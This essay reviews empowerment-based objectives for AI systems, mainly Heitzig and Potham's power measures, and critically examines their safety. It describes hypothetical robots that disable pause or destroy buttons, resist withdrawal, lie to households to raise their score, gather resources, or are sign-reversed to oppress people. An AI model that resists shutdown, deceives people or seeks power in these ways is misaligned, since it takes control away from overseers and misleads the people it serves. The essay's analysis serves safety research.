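To find out how often this happens, the researchers built a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. A program generated layouts with different arrangements of walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a goal, earned a point and received a new goal somewhere else. Their policies stayed fixed while an assistant learned to help the user. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment and others used goal inference. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports how many of the layouts led to bystander disempowerment:

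| What the assistant could do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for a few steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where goal inference did worse, so the harm can't be blamed on empowerment itself. Neither objective takes the bystander into account, and an assistant that serves one person's goals can shut a neighbour in as easily as one that increases that person's options.

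With the empowerment objective, the most capable assistant disempowered bystanders least often. That assistant can move any box, which gives it more ways to free the user, and it has no body that could block a hallway. Goal inference may have led to more harm from freezing because an assistant pursuing a single goal loses nothing by freezing someone who might get in the way. A frozen person is also an obstacle, which matters more when the objective includes all the places the user could go. But in one hand-designed layout, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment still learned to freeze the bystander more and more often.

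The percentages don't show how often bystanders would lose influence in ordinary buildings. In the generated layouts, the user started out trapped and the bystander had a clear path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The bystander also couldn't complain or learn to avoid the assistant. Although the definition concerns people's actual behaviour, the tests estimated influence from random moves, so they measured something closer to what each person could have done.

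The shape of the space seems to matter more than a conflict between people's goals. An empowering assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions of one hallway, which differed in where the goals and keys were placed. In the other four, a goal lay in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there.

Preference satisfaction has one possible advantage that these tests could not show, because the simulated users cared only about reaching their own goals. Many people care about their neighbours, and a tenant who does would want the robot to use the alcove. An assistant that served this tenant's preferences would have a reason to use it, whereas the tenant's own empowerment is the same either way.

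### Adding up people's power

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in the 106 versions of the hallway where the bystander had been disempowered. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half of them, and in the rest it stayed near its level with a random assistant. However, the user reached fewer goals than with an assistant that served only them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* treats this as a serious drawback, but a user has no obvious claim to help that works by shutting someone else in.

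A sum also ignores how power is distributed. Two people with 1 bit each have the same total as one person with 2 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham had already proposed an objective for AI systems that serve whole populations in 2025, and in 2026 Heitzig and Potham derived this measure of people's combined power from axioms:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone the robot takes into account. I is each person's goal-attainment power, and ξ (xi) is a number above 0 that sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people:

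- if both have 1 bit, P = −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0;
- if one has 2 bits and the other has 0, P = −log₂(1/4 + 1) ≈ −0.32;
- if one has 10 bits and the other has 0, P ≈ −0.001.

P stays below 0 however powerful the first person becomes, so no finite gain to them makes up for the other person's lost bit. In the corridor, P is 1 if the robot uses the alcove and −0.32 otherwise.

The derivation resembles the one for individual power, with people in place of goals. Again, delaying everyone's goals equally must not change which situation is better. But adding an all-powerful person must change nothing, so each person's term in the sum shrinks to zero as their power grows. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must also raise P, whereas evening out one person's capabilities across their goals lowers I. Instead of requiring that transfers between people raise P, the designer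 can require that some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who started out equally powerful. This gives the same formula.

### Is so much aversion to inequality defensible?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, which here means that everyone should keep some choices regardless of what others would gain. That is a good reason to protect a person's last bit, since someone with 0 bits has no choice at all.

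But the formula protects much more than the last bit. Suppose two people each have 1,024 options, or 10 bits, and one drops to 512. With ξ = 1, no gain to the other can make up for this either, because the first person's term alone is as large as the two terms combined were before. Few people would consider having more than 512 options a minimal right. This result follows from the axiom about delays, which prevents the ranking from depending on how much power people have overall.

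The protection becomes weak when more people gain. With ξ = 1, two others who each go from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 can make up for one person losing their last bit. If ten others gain, about 0.15 extra bits each is enough. In general, a person's last bit is safe from any gain to k others who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the gains of 100,000 others would take a ξ of about 17, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone but the least powerful. A designer who believes in minimal rights could more simply forbid the robot to take away anyone's last choice.

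The formula gives more attractive results for sharing resources. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to split them equally between two people who turn them into power equally well, unless larger shares bring steeply rising returns. Suppose instead that one person gets one bit of power from each unit of money, while another, who uses a wheelchair, needs two units for each bit. With ten units to share and ξ = 1, the robot gives six to the wheelchair user, who gets 3 bits, and four to the other person, who gets 4 bits. A robot that maximised total bits would give all ten units to the other person.

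P also doesn't depend on history. Suppose the corridor has no alcove, and the tenant can use one more room than the neighbour. Pushing the crate down the corridor then scores −0.26 and leaving it scores −0.32, so the robot frees the tenant by trapping the neighbour. Most people would think it matters that the neighbour could get out that morning and that the robot would be shutting them in.

If exactly one of two equally placed people can get out each day, P also gives the robot no reason to let them take turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that adds up each person's power over their lifetime before comparing people. With ξ above 1 and the other parameters set to 1, it would favour taking turns. They compare people at each moment instead, mostly for practical reasons, such as being able to use the result as a reward.

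### The parallel problem with preferences

Adding up preferences also requires comparing different people's wants, which have no natural unit. If wants have no upper limit, a person with enormous wants, called a "utility monster" in philosophy, could claim nearly everything. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by scoring each person's ability to achieve a goal from 0 to 1, regardless of how badly they want it.

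The drawback is that the robot can't take urgency into account. A neighbour who needs to get to hospital and one who is going out for milk each lose 2 bits when the crate shuts them in. A system that combined preferences would give more weight to the first neighbour, if it could find out about the emergency. But it might shut in a neighbour who planned to stay home all day, while a robot that maximised P would protect their way out in case they changed their mind.

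Comparing people's power in bits also depends on how finely the designer divides up their goals. Suppose a chess player and a gardener can each do everything they might want to do, but the robot's list contains 16 goals for the chess player and 4 for the gardener. The chess player then has 4 bits and the gardener has 2, so the robot will tend to help the gardener first. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which removes the separate list, but the result then depends on how finely the robot's world model divides up states.

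### Users who would harm others

A user might want more power to hurt someone. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be cautious about supplying the means, because aversion to inequality gives extra weight to the victim's loss. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis.

The strength of that caution depends on ξ. Suppose the tenant and the neighbour have 2 bits each, and the tenant asks for control of the building's electronic locks. This would raise the tenant's power to 3 bits, but the tenant might use it to lock the neighbour in, leaving them with 0. If the robot considers one later moment, and the other parameters are 1, it hands over control whenever it thinks the chance of abuse is below these levels:

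| ξ | Highest acceptable chance of abuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.4% |

A building manager would be reckless to give someone control of the locks if there were a 17% chance that the person would imprison a neighbour. Even a 1.4% chance seems high when the benefit is a small convenience.

The robot also has to estimate the chance of abuse, which is difficult for a goal-agnostic system. To calculate the neighbour's power, Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. If the tenant says "I want to lock my neighbour in", that goal gets no extra weight. A designer could let the threat change the robot's predictions of the tenant's behaviour, but the robot would then be estimating what this tenant wants. An assistant that infers preferences would notice the threat, but might help carry it out if it served only the tenant. Both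 designs need a rule or an objective that protects the neighbour.

A bystander can lose power without being wronged. A formal notice about broken heating reduces the landlord's options by making the repair harder to ignore. If the tenant has 2 bits and the landlord has 10, a robot with ξ = 1 would send a notice that gave the tenant one more bit, even if the landlord lost five. Sending it seems right, but the landlord's greater power is a poor reason to do so. If the landlord were a pensioner with 2 bits and the tenant had 10, the robot would refuse to send a notice that gave the tenant one bit and took one from the landlord, even though the landlord would have the same duty to repair the heating.

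### Who decides whose power counts

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single person, which it notes is equivalent to treating everyone except the assistant as one agent. Treating a building's residents as one agent would hide the neighbour's loss, because the group's influence could rise while one member was shut in. The paper also says that a designer could easily choose one individual to empower, and warns designers to take care because power has historically been unequal. Reversing the sign of the reward would make the assistant reduce someone's empowerment, and the paper raises the possibility of people using this against political opponents.

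In practice, the company that sells the assistant will probably decide, unless the law does. The company has a commercial reason to put its customer first, and the neighbour may not know which company to complain to. The customer's wishes can't settle the dispute, because it is about how far the customer's power should extend.

Even a designer who wanted to include everyone would have to decide who "everyone" is. Heitzig and Potham expect problems over who counts as human and over changes in population. In their formula, each person with finite power adds a term to the sum, which lowers P. With ξ = 1, a tenant with 2 bits and a neighbour with 0 have a P of −0.32. If the neighbour died and the robot took them off the list, P would rise to 2. Keeping the dead on the list at 0 bits would prevent this rise, but every birth would still lower P. If the list also included unborn people at 0 bits,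 the robot would have a reason to bring about as many of their births as it could.

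## Whether an AI that pursues human power would be safe

Supporters of the capacity aim often argue that it is also safer. An AI that doesn't need a detailed model of what people value can't act on a mistaken one. And if its reward depends on human power, it has a reason to let people correct it and to avoid irreversible acts, because both protect what people can do later. Heitzig and Potham hope that this caution will follow from a single objective, so designers don't have to add a rule for each kind of danger.

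### Whose options the AI protects

Other researchers have tried to make AI systems cautious by penalising side effects. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue some extra goals besides its task, compared with doing nothing. Under either method, a cleaning robot has a reason not to smash a vase in its way.

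Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure options from the AI's point of view. Suppose a maintenance robot changes the lock on a tenant's storeroom so that only the robot's master key fits. The tenant has lost the storeroom, but the robot may incur almost no penalty because it can still go everywhere. If it gave the tenant its only master key, the penalty could be large because its own options would shrink. A robot that pursued human power would leave the lock alone and might well hand over the key.

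However, attainable utility preservation has one advantage in that it also penalises an AI for becoming better at pursuing its extra goals, which discourages it from gathering power. Heitzig and Potham's objective contains no such penalty.

### Long-term power

That objective, which they call L, extends their measure of people's combined power into the future. For each possible future, the robot converts the power people would have at each moment into a penalty that grows as their power shrinks. It adds up the penalties, giving later ones less weight, then averages over the futures and converts the result back into bits. Separate settings control how strongly it avoids uneven power over time and how strongly it avoids uncertain outcomes.

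In the simplest case, with one person, one later moment and these settings at 1, the penalty for having I bits is 2^−I. If the person is certain to have 2 bits, L is 2. If a coin toss decides whether they have 4 bits or none, the average power is the same, but the average penalty is (1/16 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.53 and L is only 0.91. Replacing the 4 bits with a larger number would raise L only slightly, because an even chance of having no power keeps L below 1.

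The robot therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible acts that might leave people powerless, but that reason is weaker when they have less power to begin with. If someone has 10 bits of power, the robot will not accept more than about a 0.1% risk of leaving them with none, whatever they might gain. If they have 2 bits, the limit is 25%. Raising the setting for uncertainty from 1 to 3 would lower that limit to 1.6%.

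### Maximising softly

Heitzig and Potham want the robot to choose actions at random, with the probability of each proportional to 2^(βQ), rather than always take the action with the highest L. Q is the action's value in bits, based on the L that the robot expects afterwards, and β sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher Q. With β = 5, an action worth one bit more than another is 32 times as likely.

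The maximisation is soft because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to extremes. The robot's model of the world may also contain errors that make a harmful action look empowering.

Softness gives limited protection against such errors. If the model overrates a harmful plan by two bits, β = 5 multiplies the odds of choosing that plan by about 1,000. With β = 1 the factor is only 4, but the robot takes an action that is one bit worse half as often as the better one. That would be reckless if the worse action were irreversible. Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of β as a trade-off between these risks.

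### Promises that people can plan around

A robot that labels its buttons and keeps its commitments gives people more power than one whose reactions they have to guess. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot that can commit in advance to any plan does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. The robot's behaviour stays the same, but the person knows what to expect and can choose accordingly.

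The proof assumes one perfectly rational person, a robot that maximises fully and a promise that the robot cannot break. A real robot also couldn't explain its whole plan to anyone, so Heitzig and Potham suggest a few buttons, each of which commits the robot to a different plan. The robot would sort people's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, find the best plan for each group, and move each goal to the group whose plan served it best. It would repeat the last two steps until the groups stopped changing. With three buttons, the tenant's assistant might offer one plan for getting repairs, one for saving money and one for moving out.

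A predictable robot is easier to supervise, but an unbreakable promise is dangerous if it rests on a mistake. Suppose the assistant has bound itself to send a formal notice after two unanswered reminders, and a new law then makes such notices grounds for eviction. The tenant would want to release it from the promise. The theorem doesn't cover this problem, because the robot in it already has a correct model of everything that might happen.

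### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their robot would let people switch it off. In their model, the robot helps one person and decides whether two buttons work. One pauses the robot until the person starts it again, and the other destroys it. Each working button adds a bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether to press it. Apart from the buttons, the person has y bits of power while the robot is active and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q.

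For most parameter values, the robot keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. Having the option to pause the robot can be worth more to the person than the help they lose during a pause, whereas destroying the robot ends its help permanently. The robot also disables the pause button if it expects to be paused for too much of the time or if its help is valuable enough.

In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot keeps the pause button working if p is below about 1/11, or 9%. However, the calculation in their appendix doesn't match their definition of L. With the simplest settings, the definition gives a penalty of 2^−I for I bits of power, but the appendix uses 1/I. This makes the loss of 10 bits look like a fall of a tenth, when it actually means that the person can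 reach about a thousand times fewer goals. With the penalty from the definition, the robot keeps the pause button working only if

p < 1 / (γ × (2^(y − x) − 1))

The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more useful:

| Bits of power that the robot's help adds | Highest acceptable chance of a pause at each step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The limit for the destroy button is much lower. If the robot's help adds 3 bits and pauses are rare, the robot leaves that button working only if q is below about 0.03%. Heitzig and Potham's general conclusion still holds after the correction, but their robot tolerates much less interference than the published example suggests. The robot also becomes less willing to accept a pause as it becomes more capable, when people would most need to be able to stop it.

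The result also depends on full maximisation. Disabling the pause button for a single step reduces the person's power very little, so a soft maximiser has only a weak reason not to do it. With β = 5, a robot that chose again at every step would keep the pause button working only about 51% of the time, even if it expected almost no pauses. A much higher β would restore the result but remove most of the softness.

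### When the robot itself is faulty

The two-button model leaves out the main reason for having a switch. In the model, the robot is always helpful and the person presses the buttons at random, so stopping the robot never prevents harm.

Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that a robot should plan for its own corruption might fill this gap, though they have not combined it with the buttons. Suppose a person will have 5 bits of power with a working robot, 3 with no robot and none with a corrupted one. The person would always destroy a corrupted robot if they could, but would destroy a working one by mistake 10% of the time. Ignoring the extra bit the button itself provides, a robot that looked ahead to one later moment would keep the destroy button working if it put the chance of its own corruption above about 1%, but would disable the button if it put that chance at 0.1%.

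People's ability to stop the robot would then depend on the robot's estimate of its own reliability, which a faulty robot may well get wrong. The robot in the off-switch game has a similar weakness, because it loses its reason to wait once it is sure of what the person wants.

### Making correction the only goal

AI-safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goals and shut it down. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI model's overriding objective. The model would aim to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. It would protect itself only to keep them in control, so it would have no reason to disable a destroy button they wanted to use.

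The two proposals, both of which Potham worked on, use "empower" in different senses. L covers all the goals people might have, and destroying the robot is only one of them. Potham and Harms give priority to human control over the AI. Suppose a company decides to withdraw an assistant that a million tenants rely on. An AI that maximised L would have a reason to resist, because the tenants would lose power. A corrigible AI whose principals were the company's staff would shut down. Obeying the staff is safer if the AI has a hidden fault, but it leaves the tenants unprotected if the staff use the AI against them.

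Robert Wiblin's summary of his podcast interview with Harms explains that corrigibility should be the only goal because an AI that also aims at something else, such as curing cancer, has a reason to resist any correction that would interfere with that aim. Heitzig and Potham's robot shows that this can happen even when the other aim is human power. But Harms calls his own approach "extremely dangerous" and thinks slowing the development of more capable AI would be much wiser, if that is possible.

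### Lies that increase people's power

Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might deceive people about one another. Suppose ten households could share a new boiler, but each will pay only if it expects the others to pay, and none expects that. If the robot falsely tells each household that the other nine have already paid, all ten may pay. Everyone would then have a warm flat and more power, so L would rise.

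A possible remedy is to penalise the robot for any gap between what people expect of one another and what the robot predicts. This would discourage some lies and give the robot a reason to share its predictions, but it wouldn't stop the lie about the boiler. Once the households believe that lie, they do pay, so their expectations of one another are accurate and there is no gap to penalise. The penalty also doesn't cover lies about anything other than how people will act, such as the state of the old boiler.

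Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise human power as L measures it. The households might well find them undesirable, even if their flats are warm. They would also have good reason to distrust the robot the next time it told them something true, and L reflects that distrust only if the robot's model predicts it.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* makes a related criticism of both proposals. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, and it is very hard to draw a principled line between advice that changes them and manipulation. A corrigible AI that had talked its principals into approving all its plans would still take orders from them, but they would control it in name only. L doesn't distinguish advice from manipulation either, because it counts every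 goal on its list, regardless of which one the robot has led the person to adopt.

### A robot that gains more than it gives

The robot might also acquire more power than it passes on. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and tells people what it finds, some of which only the robot can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power grows too. But as the robot gets better at helping, people have more to lose when it stops, so it has a stronger reason to disable the pause button.

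There is some evidence that maximising power at a larger scale leads to such behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained agents to increase their own empowerment and found that they gathered resources, changed their environment and tried to survive. In Crafter, a survival game, they built a house, for example. These agents were not helping anyone, but an AI that pursued human power would often need resources too, and L gives it no reason to let people control those resources unless that would let people do more. Its objective would also differ from the agents' objective mainly in whose options it counted, so a mistake about that could be very dangerous.

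### How a measure of power can go wrong

An AI that doesn't model people's values in detail can still be wrong about their power, and strong optimisation makes such errors worse. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that would all leave the tenant with the same power, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it will overestimate the tenant's power under that plan by more than 3 bits on average. An AI that pursued a slightly wrong reward would fail in the same way.

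Errors can also be systematic. If the robot's model assumes that the tenant can understand any legal document, the robot will count a 200-page guide to housing law as a large gain in the tenant's power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training may produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and that the robot would then engage in "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to look for such failures.

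A formula for human power can itself be wrong. Harms once proposed one that compared two imagined cases. In the first, a person's action expressed the values that the formula used to judge the outcome, but the person's real values were different. In the second, the baseline, the action matched the person's real values. An AI scored well if the outcome was good in the first case and bad in the second. People's actions usually match their values, so the second case is the one that would normally occur, and an AI could score well by making the world as bad as possible. Harms later realised this and discarded the formula. As far as he knows, none of the researchers who had read it noticed the problem.

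An AI that pursues human power still needs some understanding of values. To calculate the tenant's power, it must know who counts as a person, what counts as the tenant's action and how the tenant would pursue each goal. Suppose the tenant clicks "agree" on a form that the assistant designed so that nobody would read it. If the click counts as the tenant's own choice, the assistant can credit the tenant with decisions they never really made. A designer has to settle fewer of these questions than a full account of human values would require, but a wrong answer could do just as much damage. For example, an AI that didn't recognise patients in a coma as people would have no reason to protect them.

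Finally, someone could reverse the sign of L, just as they could with effective empowerment, and use the AI to oppress people. This objection isn't specific to pursuing power, since an AI that satisfies preferences would also be terrible if someone reversed its objective. But a goal-agnostic measure would suit an oppressor particularly well, because they could apply it to a whole population without finding out what each person wants.

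### What a trained system has shown

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on an earlier version of their objective. The robot shared a small grid with a simulated person, who was behind a locked door and couldn't open it. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

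This shows that a robot with this objective can help someone without estimating their goal. But five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety, because the grid had no pause button and no second person for the robot to deceive.

The results about promises and buttons come from mathematical models with a single person, a correct world model and full maximisation. Heitzig and Potham offer only conjecture, without formal analysis, about false beliefs, gaining power, following social norms and handing people the means to harm themselves. They plan a follow-up paper on estimating their measures in larger worlds, and say that tests with real people in safety-critical settings are badly needed.

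A small experiment could already test the safety claim more directly. Researchers could add a working pause button to the grid and give some of the robots a faulty model, for example one that treats a closed door as open. They could then measure how often the person succeeded in pausing a robot that was shutting them in, and whether they succeeded less often as the robot's help became more valuable. They could also use the grid to compare L with two alternatives, a side-effect penalty and corrigibility as the only goal. Adding a second person would show whether the robot learned to mislead each person about the other.
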